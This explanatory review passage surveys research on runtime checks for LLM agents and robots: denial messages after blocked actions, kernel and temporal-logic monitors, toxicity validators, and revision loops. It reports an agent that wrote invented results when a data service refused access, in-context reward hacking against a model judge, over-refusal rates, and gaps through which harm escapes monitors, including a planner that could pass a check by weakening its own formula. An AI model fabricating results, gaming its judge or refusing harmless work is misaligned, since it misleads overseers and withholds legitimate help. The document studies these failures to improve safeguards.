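Task success was 72.7% without checks, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations. The difference between the last two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but it suggests that an explanation can recover some of the success lost to blocking.

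*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of denial in 70 cases where an attacker had planted instructions in the data an agent read. The agent had to ignore those instructions and finish the user's task. Among cases with at least one denial, agents finished the task in 50.0% with a structured reason, 32.5% with a generic message and 34.9% with no message. The percentages imply that the generic group contained 40 cases and the structured group at most 64, so the difference between those two groups could easily be chance (p is at least 0.08). The generic message did no better than no message, which at least fits the idea that an agent needs to know the reason.

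Mahmud and colleagues also found that detailed feedback improved code repair only slightly, but their models had already received the requirement, which a bare denial leaves out.

### What the message needs to contain

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, separated the parts of a failure message. Two models played 50 short text adventures in which they had to submit a plan of up to four commands, such as "go east" and "open chest". If a command was impossible, the model received feedback and could try again, with four model calls in total. The table shows the number of games solved:

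| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of valid commands. The location added little, and the format made almost no difference. Extra attempts didn't make up for the missing list. In a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved four with the original error message, whether it had four, six or eight calls.

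The games suit this kind of feedback unusually well because each could be won in a few steps and the list contained up to 12 commands, so it often included the one the model needed. Feedback about a rule on tests can help in a similar way by naming the test command, but when a rule forbids cancelling a ticket, there is usually no valid alternative to suggest.

A program can sometimes find a small change that would make a denied call acceptable, such as refunding the original payment method instead of another card. Sankar and colleagues' search found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. Those 252 were a small part of the 1,613 policy denials. In most of the 1,613, the agent needed to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval or not make the call at all. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so its effect on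 agents is unknown.

More capable models may need to be told only why they failed. *LEAF* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, gave each model one retry after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered in 43.3% of cases when told only that it had failed, 53.3% when also told by how much, and 93.3% when told the physical cause. Agents given a tested repair instead of the cause tended to follow it mechanically and adjusted less when the robot's position or contact with an object changed.

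The effect of a message also depends on the model. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), removing a warning's text improved Qwen-3-8B's results but worsened GLM-4.7's. Replacing the generic warning with an explanation fitted to the situation substantially worsened MiniMax-M2.1's results.

Even the position of the message matters. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave models the same advice about failed tool calls in different parts of the conversation. When a call could not succeed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 100% of cases if the failed call stayed in the conversation and the advice followed as a new user message. It stopped in only 2% if the system deleted the failed call and added the advice to the earlier request.

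In a small test with a coding agent, the better position and explicit advice also led to more honest reports. With both, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs when a data service refused access. Without the added advice, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other 5.

### Microseconds for a check, seconds for a model

ActPlane's checks take very little time. The developers measured common operations with no rules and with 100 rules, none of which fired. The times are in microseconds, or millionths of a second:

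| Operation | No rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Create a process | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| Load and run a program | 248.3 | 317.0 |
| Open a file | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| Write to a file | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Open a network connection | 0.6 | 3.2 |

With 100 rules, ActPlane would add about 2 milliseconds to a tool call that started ten programs and opened 100 files. One turn of a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds, at least 900 times as long as that delay. With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of recorded agent actions by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel, which starts many programs and opens many files, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%.

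These figures don't include the time an agent takes after a denial to read the message and choose another action. That takes at least one model turn, so a single false alarm adds more delay than many thousands of checks. This comparison doesn't hold for slower checks, such as the line-by-line analysis that Lunghi and colleagues used.

### Harm that the check can't observe

The developers also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks that could be completed only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for each task from its description alone. For 58 tasks, the description included no action that the operating system could observe, so the model wrote no rules.

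Without ActPlane, the agent caused an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%) before the harm was complete. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it, because a rule matched a harmless operation close to the forbidden one.

This result mainly measures blocking, because the developers didn't run a version without explanations, and an explanation can't help an agent finish a task that has no safe solution. The rules were also easier to write because the task descriptions often named the files or commands involved. The model would have fewer clues if an agent caused harm during an innocent task.

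ActPlane missed 28 unsafe outcomes. In some, the harm was in a message to a person. In others, the agent wrote harmful content to a file it was allowed to change. The rest happened inside another service, for example as an upload or a database change, where ActPlane didn't observe the individual operations. More kernel rules wouldn't help with the first two kinds, because the operations are the same whether the text is harmful or harmless.

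Checks on tool calls have the same gap. Some of the attacks in Sankar and colleagues' tests aimed only to put something harmful in the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of cases without the checks and 30.2% with them.

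## Robot plans checked against ordering rules

Rules like "run the tests before committing" restrict the order of events, and robots need such rules too. But a spill or a collision can't be undone like a commit, so the check has to predict an action's effects before the robot moves. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a check for robots controlled by a language model. The "chip" is a program that examines each action the model proposes before the robot carries it out.

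### A rule with three states

One of their rules is that the robot has to enter the living room before the bathroom. Yang and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The rule becomes:

(not in the bathroom) until (in the living room)

A program can convert such a formula into an automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events occur. This one has three states:

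| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The robot enters neither room | Waiting |
| Waiting | The robot enters the living room | Satisfied |
| Waiting | The robot enters the bathroom | Violated |
| Satisfied | Anything | Satisfied |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

"Until" has a strong and a weak form. The strong form requires the robot to enter the living room at some point. The weak form, which the researchers use for most rules of this kind, also allows the robot to never leave the kitchen.

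In the paper's example, the robot starts in the kitchen and has to go to the toilet. A second rule requires it to enter the bedroom before the living room. The table shows the state that each proposed move would lead to:

| Proposed move | Living room before bathroom | Bedroom before living room | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | Violated | Waiting | Blocked |
| Living room | Satisfied | Violated | Blocked |
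| Bedroom | Waiting | Satisfied | Allowed |
| Living room | Satisfied | Satisfied | Allowed |
| Bathroom | Satisfied | Satisfied | Allowed |

A blocked move leaves both rules in their earlier state, because the robot hasn't moved.

### From a blocked action to a new plan

The whole procedure works as follows:

1. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates each one into a formula, and an expert checks the formulas.
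2. The software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into a single automaton.
3. When the model proposes an action, the software works out which facts the action would change, such as the robot's location or whether the fridge is open, and advances the automaton.
4. If the action would break a rule, the software blocks it. GPT-4 then receives the rules, the earlier actions and the predicted change, and writes a short explanation of the violation.
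5. The software adds the explanation to the planning model's prompt, and the model proposes another action.

Blocking alone would leave the prompt unchanged, so the model would probably propose the same action or a similar one. The explanation gives it a reason to choose a different action. GPT-4 puts the explanation into words but does not detect the violations, because Yang and colleagues consider language models too unreliable for that.

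No single action can break a rule such as "if you open the fridge, close it later", because the robot could still close it at a later step. The software therefore enforces these rules when the model signals that it has finished. In one run with ten rules, the model had to deliver a book to a bookshelf. It tried to stop after shelving the book, but the rules also required it to visit the television and deliver some mail. It did both and tried to stop again, but it still had to visit a statue because its route had crossed the hallway. The automaton tracks the places a robot passes through as well as its destinations.

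### Rules in the prompt and rules in a monitor

The researchers tested the chip in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks with one to five rules each. One set of tests used only rules about visiting rooms, such as which room to enter first or how many times the robot may enter a room. The other added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge. Safety is the share of runs that broke no rule, and success is the share that reached the goal.

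| Planner | Success, rooms | Safety, rooms | Success, objects | Safety, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rate was predictable because the researchers used the same automaton to block actions and to define violations. The 98% success rate is more informative because it shows that the model nearly always found another way to finish. This was easier than usual, since each prompt included a complete sequence of actions that would have been correct without the rules.

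The physical robot tests used Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics, with two tasks and up to ten rules. With the rules only in the prompt, the safety rate was 75% for fewer than five rules and 0% for more than five. With the chip, it was 100% throughout. Both methods succeeded in 98% of runs. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The chip stopped the robot safely, while the planners without it attempted the task and broke the rules.

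### Naming the broken rule

Yang and colleagues didn't test a version that blocks actions without explaining why. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, made a similar comparison for simulated teams of machines. Their language model writes a plan and a set of formulas in signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic to measured quantities and clock times. One program checks for contradictions between the plan and the formulas, and another searches for movements that satisfy both.

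In one task, two trucks have to reach their destinations in parallel within 20 seconds and stay at least a meter apart. The model's first plan would have brought both trucks to the same point at the same moment. The program reported the distance rule that the plan broke and the two movements involved. The model's next plan avoided the collision but sent one truck on a 37-meter detour, which it could not finish in 20 seconds at one meter per second. After a message about the deadline, the model found two 20-meter routes that kept the trucks apart.

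The table shows the share of 140 runs per model and setting that fulfilled the original request:

| After a failed search for movements | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new plan | 54.3% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| New plan, told only that an error occurred | 63.6% | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| New plan, told what went wrong | 87.9% | 81.4% | 76.4% |

Detailed error messages helped much more here than in the crash-test repairs, where even the shortest message included the requirement. A message that reports only a failure doesn't identify the problem, which could be a route, a deadline or the choice of machine.

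The loop also accepted some plans that didn't do what the user had asked. With GPT-5, it produced valid movements in 91.4% of runs, but only 87.9% fulfilled the request. In some runs of the truck task, the model avoided the collision by sending the trucks one after the other and dropped the requirement to move in parallel. The plan was physically safe, so the program reported no problem. Because the model writes the formulas as well as the plan, it could in principle also pass the check by weakening a formula.

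### Rules that a second model writes

In *LogicGuard*, Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) use a language model to write the rules. It reads the record of a finished run and turns mistakes into formulas, such as "if you have a wooden pickaxe, don't make another". An automaton then checks every action the planner proposes in later runs. If an action breaks a rule, the planner is told which one and chooses again.

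On 100 simulated household tasks, completion rose from 47% to 72%. The second model wrote rules only after failed tasks, in up to two rounds. The comparison doesn't include a planner that retried those tasks without new rules, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In the video game Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%.

Most of the published Minecraft rules prevent wasted or impossible steps, not harm. LogicGuard deletes a rule once the planner has triggered it too often, in case the rule is too strict. That is reasonable for a rule about pickaxes, but the same policy could delete a safety rule if a planner kept proposing a dangerous action. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes the opposite policy, in which the robot halts after any violation and the monitor rejects all further actions.

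### Checking a route in stages

T3 Planner, by Li and Zhao (2025), checks a robot's route in three stages. A language model first lists the places to visit, and a program checks the order and the forbidden areas. The model then assigns times, which the program checks against the deadlines. Finally, the model writes a program to steer the robot, which the system tests in simulation. The check calculates a robustness score, which is negative when the route breaks a rule. If the rule requires a distance of at least 1 meter and the robot comes within 0.7 meters, the score is −0.3.

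After a failure, the model gets its rejected plan back and has to work out the cause itself. With GPT-4o, the system completed 84% to 92% of the tasks in three two-dimensional simulations. AutoTAMP, an earlier system in which the model only translates the instruction and a conventional planner does the planning, completed 50% to 61%.

Much of this difference may come from the formulas, since people had checked the ones T3 Planner used, while AutoTAMP relied on the model's own translations. Li and Zhao trace most of AutoTAMP's failures to translation errors. When they removed the formula from the prompt, success on tasks with locked rooms and keys fell from 96% to 22%, though it fell only slightly in the other two simulations.

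### Rules learned from recorded trips

EvoPlan, by Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), uses two kinds of checks. The first tests the order of actions. Each action has a list of conditions that must hold before it starts, and a program steps through the plan until a condition fails. The program then reports to the model which action failed and which condition was unmet.

In a block-stacking example, the model's first plan failed at the fourth action. The second ran to the end but missed the goal, the third failed again, and the fourth was correct and half as long as the second. With this check, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B solved 98.5% of 134 text-based household tasks.

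EvoPlan keeps a pool of candidate plans and improves the best ones. On a harder set of block-stacking problems, a plain loop that repaired one plan at a time solved 88%, compared with 74% to 82% for EvoPlan, although the loop's plans were longer.

The second check covers movement, using a formula the system learns from recordings of earlier trips. All the recorded trips were acceptable, so the researchers created bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot speed or crowd a pedestrian. They then searched for a formula that separates the acceptable trips from the altered ones. The formula learned from sidewalk trips has 17 clauses that must always hold, including a minimum clearance of 0.48 meters, but it contains no ordering rules.

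If a planned route violates the formula, the robot doesn't drive it. The system keeps the part that passed and asks the model to replan from there. In simulation, four of five missions among 9 to 15 walking people ended without a collision. In the fifth, the robot was already in a position where the system couldn't find an acceptable route through the crowd in time, so rejecting bad plans wasn't enough to prevent a collision.

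### Tests on physical robots in 2026

Nukapotula and colleagues also ran EvoPlan on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in an office. When someone came too close, the robot adjusted its route in a median of 0.22 seconds, while a new plan from the language model took 18 seconds. The closest approach in six complete runs was 0.975 meters, slightly under the 1-meter minimum, and the robot didn't touch anyone. A moving robot can't wait for the model to try again, so a fast check also needs a fast response. A simple distance limit triggered the new plans, so these runs don't test the learned formula.

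*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used automata to check whether robot arms followed rules such as closing a jar before lifting it. The arms were controlled by models that turn camera images directly into movements. The automata recorded violations but did not intervene. In simulation, models trained on safe demonstrations broke a rule in 6% to 21% of the runs in which they completed the task. Similar failures occurred on a physical Franka arm, although the simulated and physical results agreed only partly.

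Models without this training broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but often because they never touched anything. The rules use the weak form of "until", so an arm that doesn't move always obeys them. In runs where the models did touch an object, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. As with the airline agent, the safety rate means little without the success rate.

### What the guarantee covers

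An automaton can guarantee that the robot never takes an action that breaks the formula. As Yang and colleagues state, this guarantee assumes accurate information about the current state and a correct prediction of what the action will do. The formula must also express what the person meant.

Translation is a common source of error. One of the sample translations in Yang and colleagues' own prompt for GPT-4 seems to be reversed:

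```
rule       you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A
printed    (not holding A) until (at B)
correct    (not at B) until (holding A)
```

Suppose A is a warning light and B is a busy corridor. The printed formula lets the robot enter the corridor without the light and forbids it from picking up the light beforehand. The formula is well formed, so a syntax check would accept it.

*LTLGuard* (2026) tested how well small models translate requirements into formulas. Without further help, 95.7% of Qwen2.5-14B's formulas were well formed, but only 68.5% had the right meaning. Sometimes the sentence itself is unclear. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the example of "while avoiding A", which can apply to one part of a task or to all of it.

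Experts corrected the translations in the VirtualHome tests, but most users can't read temporal logic. The system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) uses fixed substitutions to turn each formula back into English. The user confirms or corrects the English, and the system sends any correction back to the model.

These experiments did little to test sensing. The VirtualHome tests read the state directly from the simulator, and the planners on Spot had access to the state of every object. If a robot misidentified the hallway as the living room, the automaton would move to "satisfied" and allow the robot into the bathroom.

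The closest reported case comes from EvoPlan's tests with simulated pedestrians. An early version of the check considered only the space directly ahead at the next step, so it missed people who were about to cross from the side. These crossings caused 65% of the remaining collisions. The simulator supplied everyone's exact position, so the problem was which measurements the check used.

The researchers then had the check predict five steps ahead in all directions, assuming that people keep walking at the same speed. For one navigation program, the final check prevented 82% of the collisions in which the robot walked into someone in front of it, but only 35% of those in which paths crossed. Dai and colleagues found that, with GPT-5, an earlier planning system produced valid plans on its own simplified grid in 85% to 95% of runs, but none of them worked in a household simulator. Some of these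 failures came from converting grid movements to simulator actions.

The check misses hazards that no rule mentions, even when the formula is correct, the sensing is perfect and the predictions are accurate. In the book-delivery run, one of the ten rules required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book. No rule required it to turn the machine off, and the published plan ends with the machine still on.

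Learning rules from recordings leaves similar gaps. Altered recordings that showed unsuitable behavior in crowds had improved a formula's ability to detect such behavior, but when Nukapotula and colleagues left them out, the new formula kept only 4% of that improvement. Even with those recordings, the formula flagged only 52% of 1,696 simulated contacts with people, and it also flagged 22% of the periods without contact.

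## Toxicity scores and format rules for written text

A robot's monitor can read a position or the state of a door, but fewer properties of written text can be checked this directly. A program can find a phone number in a reply or an empty required field. To detect an insult or a threat, it usually needs a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful.

Suppose a shop has a model answer complaints about deliveries. Each answer must include an order number, contain no personal data and score below 10% for toxicity. One draft might change like this over two rounds of revision (the scores are only illustrative):

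```
draft 1   order   (missing)
          reply   "The idiots at the depot lost your parcel.
                   Call Dana on 555-0143 for a refund."
checks    order number missing; toxicity 62%, mainly insult;
          reply contains a phone number

draft 2   order   4471
          reply   "The depot lost your parcel. Ask Dana for a refund."
checks    reply contains a person's name

draft 3   order   4471
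          reply   "The depot lost your parcel."
checks    all passed
```

The last version passes every check but no longer includes instructions for getting a refund. The checks also don't verify whether 4471 is the correct order number or one the model made up to fill the field.

In an example from *N-Critics* (2023), a model had to continue a complaint about automated phone voices "that don't give a", and it wrote "damn about our frustrations or our time". One classifier scored this 57% for profanity, while another scored it only 25% for toxicity. The model received these scores with a request for a safer version, and its next attempt scored 3.5% for toxicity. The opening almost requires a swear word, so the new version may have fitted the sentence less well, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

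### Toxicity experiments from 2022 and 2023

Welleck and colleagues also trained their corrector to make text less toxic. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote the continuations, and the corrector, a second copy of GPT-2, rewrote each one up to three times. To train the corrector, the researchers paired more toxic continuations with less toxic ones, favoring pairs that differed a lot in toxicity but little in wording. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a Google service that also rates narrower categories such as insults and profanity.

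*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used the same service in a loop that required no training. After each draft, the model received a message about the highest-scoring category, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The loop stopped when overall toxicity fell below 10%, or after four corrections.

Both studies used nontoxic openings, 10,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, and generated 25 continuations for each opening. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a lower value usually means more fluent text.

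| Model and method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| GPT-2, word choice steered by DExperts | 12.8% | 25.2 |
| GPT-2, trained against toxicity with Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| GPT-2 with corrector | 2.6% | 11.8 |
| GPT-2 with corrector, told the worst category | 2.0% | 11.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.2% | 14.5 |
| ChatGPT with Perspective's scores | 4.0% | 15.7 |
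| ChatGPT with its own scores | 22.3% | 17.3 |

Neither loop reduced fluency much, unlike DExperts, which changes word probabilities as the model writes. The corrector also worked on GPT-3, a much larger model it hadn't trained with, where it lowered the toxicity rate from 18.2% to 2.5%. Feedback from outside the model was essential, since ChatGPT did slightly worse when it revised using its own scores than when it didn't revise at all.

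Neither experiment shows whether revision preserves meaning. The task was to continue an opening in any harmless way, so a bland continuation counted as much as a relevant one.

Perspective API scores guided the revisions and were also used to evaluate the results. In the ChatGPT loop, revision stopped early only if a text scored below 10%, while the evaluation counted a text as toxic only above 50%. Any text that met the stopping rule was therefore almost certain to pass. The remaining 4.0% reflects how often the model ran out of corrections, but not how often Perspective missed a toxic text.

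### Validators that ask the model again

Companies use similar loops to enforce their own rules. *Trust, but Verify* (Rajpal, 2023), a talk by the co-founder of Guardrails AI, describes a chatbot that uses a company's help pages to answer questions. A customer asks how to change a password, and the model invents the location of the setting. A validator, a check for one requirement, finds that the help pages don't support that location. The software returns the answer to the model with the relevant text and an explanation, and the second answer passes.

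Guardrails AI's *OnFailActions for Validators* lists automatic repairs and filters as well as asking the model again. In an example from Guardrails AI, the model writes "damn you!" and a validator rejects it. The "fix" setting returns "you!", "refrain" returns nothing, and "noop" returns the original text and logs the failure.

Guardrails AI's default action when a check fails is "noop", which leaves the text unchanged. In its example of a check for personal data, the validation fails, but the output still contains the person's name and email address. A developer who adds the check and forgets to choose an action gets a record of the leak but doesn't prevent it. For complex applications, Guardrails AI recommends raising an error that the surrounding program can handle, instead of asking the model again or repairing the text.

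Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy Assertions*, measured how well such retries work. In their system, a developer writes each rule as a condition with an error message. If the output still fails after the last retry, a strict rule stops the program, while a softer one logs a warning and lets the output through. They tested the softer kind with GPT-3.5 on 500 questions. One task was to write a multiple-choice quiz in JSON, a standard data format, and another was to answer in a tweet. The last column shows results with examples added to the prompt, including failed attempts with their corrections.

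| Share of outputs | No retries | Retries | Retries and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz in valid JSON | 37.6% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Quiz includes the correct answer | 34.8% | 76.6% | 94.6% |
| Tweet without hashtags | 19.8% | 67.6% | 96.2% |
| Engaging tweet | 32.2% | 36.4% | 85.0% |
| Tweet faithful to its source | 79.0% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Overall quality of tweet | 30.5% | 30.6% | 45.0% |

The prompts stated the rules even without retries, so the gains don't come from telling the model about a rule for the first time. Retries fixed nearly all the formatting errors. They also removed many hashtags, but the tweets' faithfulness to their sources fell by 8.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance with 500 questions. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the rules conflicted, so revising a tweet to meet one rule made it break another. With the added examples, overall quality rose by half while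 faithfulness fell further, so a combined score would have hidden the loss.

### Why meaning is harder to check than form

*Semantic Integrity Constraints* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to add rules for a language model's output to database queries that use the model, with hospital records as the main example. Ordinary code can enforce most of the rules people want, such as a date format, a maximum length or a list of permitted values. It can also check that a passage supposedly copied from a record appears there word for word. A summary has no exact match in the record, so another model has to judge whether it is accurate.

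In Lee and colleagues' sample query, a summary of a patient's history must not mention test results. If it does, the system retries once. If the second summary also mentions them, the query continues with that summary anyway.

Whether a text is harmful often depends on context that its words don't show. "It would be a shame if something happened to your shop" contains no offensive word but can be a threat. A news report that quotes a threat contains the same words as the threat. A word that is an insult in one dialect can be a friendly greeting in another, so a classifier trained mostly on the first dialect may flag ordinary conversation in the second. Removing the flagged words can make the news report useless or change how the speaker sounds.

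*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives error rates for a current classifier, LR-Guard, on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions that are easy to misread, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" LR-Guard flagged 10 of the safe questions (4.0%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.26%, implying that it missed 9 of the unsafe questions (4.5%).

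These are good results on difficult questions, but if 1% of texts were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be correct. Error rates in practice could be lower, because most harmless texts are less confusing than these questions, or higher, because a long answer has more places to hide something harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy on 100 handmade cases for a model that identifies the type and location of a violation. The cases include 43 of high severity, 38 of medium and 19 of low, so all 100 seem to contain a violation. If so, the test doesn't measure false alarms.

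Model judges can also miss most of the harm. In *SENTINEL* (2025), Claude Opus 4.7 judged simulated robot plans and correctly classified 95% of the safe ones. For nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, it either missed the problem or misidentified the unsafe part. Its feedback raised the share of safe plans by 5.2 percentage points, while counterexamples from a formal check raised it by 10.8. Task success rose by about the same amount with either kind of feedback.

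A loop that rewrites an existing toxic comment can compare the new version with the original. *AEGIS* (2026) marks the harmful passages and has a model rewrite the comment up to three times, stopping once it meets one threshold for toxicity and another for similarity to the original. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), a contest entry, sends a comment back for another rewrite if a classifier puts the chance of toxicity above 50%. The contest separately scored similarity of meaning by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences. Similarity scores discourage a model from deleting the whole comment, but they can miss a small change that reverses its meaning, such as a lost "not".

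### Revising an unsafe answer instead of refusing

Many safety systems refuse when a classifier raises an alert. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model try again while the user is still reading. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens, and a classifier checks the text after every 20 new ones. If the classifier raises an alert, the system deletes those 40 tokens. The model then writes a short self-criticism that starts with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and continues from there. It gets up to five attempts.

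In a separate evaluation with the HarmBench classifier, 12.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a set of sensitive questions were harmful without intervention, and 4.5% were harmful with this method. To measure quality, GPT-4o compared each answer with one of its own and rated Qwen's better 56% of the time. Contrastive decoding, which steers the model away from the words an unsafe model would choose, left 6.6% of answers harmful when applied to every answer, and GPT-4o almost never rated Qwen's answers better. When contrastive decoding was applied only after an alert, 4.6% of answers were harmful and GPT-4o rated Qwen's better 50% of the time, so most of the benefit came from leaving harmless answers alone.

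As with the airline agent, the rate of harm may be low only because the model refuses requests. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that labels any refusal it detects as safe. A loop that used this label as its only test would accept a refusal even when the question was harmless.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) inverted the feedback from a safety check. Gemini-3.7-Flash then scored 100% for safety but completed 4.7% of its tasks. With feedback from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, it scored 82.4% for safety and completed 89.7%. GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher for safety with empty or irrelevant explanations than with the normal ones, but completed fewer tasks.

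*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) measures both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests for TrajSafe, a system that intervenes in long conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B, TrajSafe reduced the share of malicious conversations that led to harmful answers from 86.4% to 9.9%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.9% to 11.6%, compared with a refusal rate of 55.5% for the existing safety classifier that best prevented harm. TrajSafe intervened in about 5% of turns, which again suggests that a system should leave most answers unchanged.

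A check can also correct an unnecessary refusal. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a safety method that made a model refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon. RISA compares the model's first response with an estimate of whether the request is harmful. If the model answered a harmful request, RISA replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the model refused a harmless one, RISA prompts it to try again with added safety guidance.

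Chang and colleagues point out that these corrections aren't equally reliable. Suppose RISA detects 90% of the errors in each direction. It then corrects 90% of the harmful answers, because a fixed refusal always works. If the model answers on 80% of its second attempts, RISA corrects only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the unnecessary refusals. RISA also releases the new answer without checking it. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmful requests should count as harmless, if new requests resemble those they used to set it.

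### Rewriting toward a judge's score

Repeated revision can raise a score without improving the text. This is called in-context reward hacking. It resembles gaming software tests but can happen without any attempt to cheat. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect comes entirely from feedback in the conversation.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. After five rewrites, the researchers compared the first copy's scores with those of human readers who used the same criteria. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

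With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did, and the readers' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the readers' scores either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in the last few. A loop that stopped at the judge's highest score could therefore have chosen a worse essay than an earlier draft.

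Pan and colleagues also describe a separate 2024 study by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging for simulated readers, and the tweets also became more toxic. The loop scored engagement, so adding a toxicity check might have prevented this. The decline in the essays is harder to prevent because the judge was already scoring the quality that got worse.

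Something similar can happen in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions from users. Because people often react warmly to an affectionate goodbye, the strongest version of this training raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some replies repeated the word.

In the essay experiment, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores depended on how much of the earlier conversation the judge was given. When GPT-3.5 rated the same essays without that conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer were given different numbers of earlier rounds, although 23 essays per setting are too few to rule out a smaller effect. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the human ratings of its later essays rose. Both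 models date from 2023, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Giving the judge only the latest draft is a simple precaution, but the judge can still miss the same problems as the writer if both are the same model.
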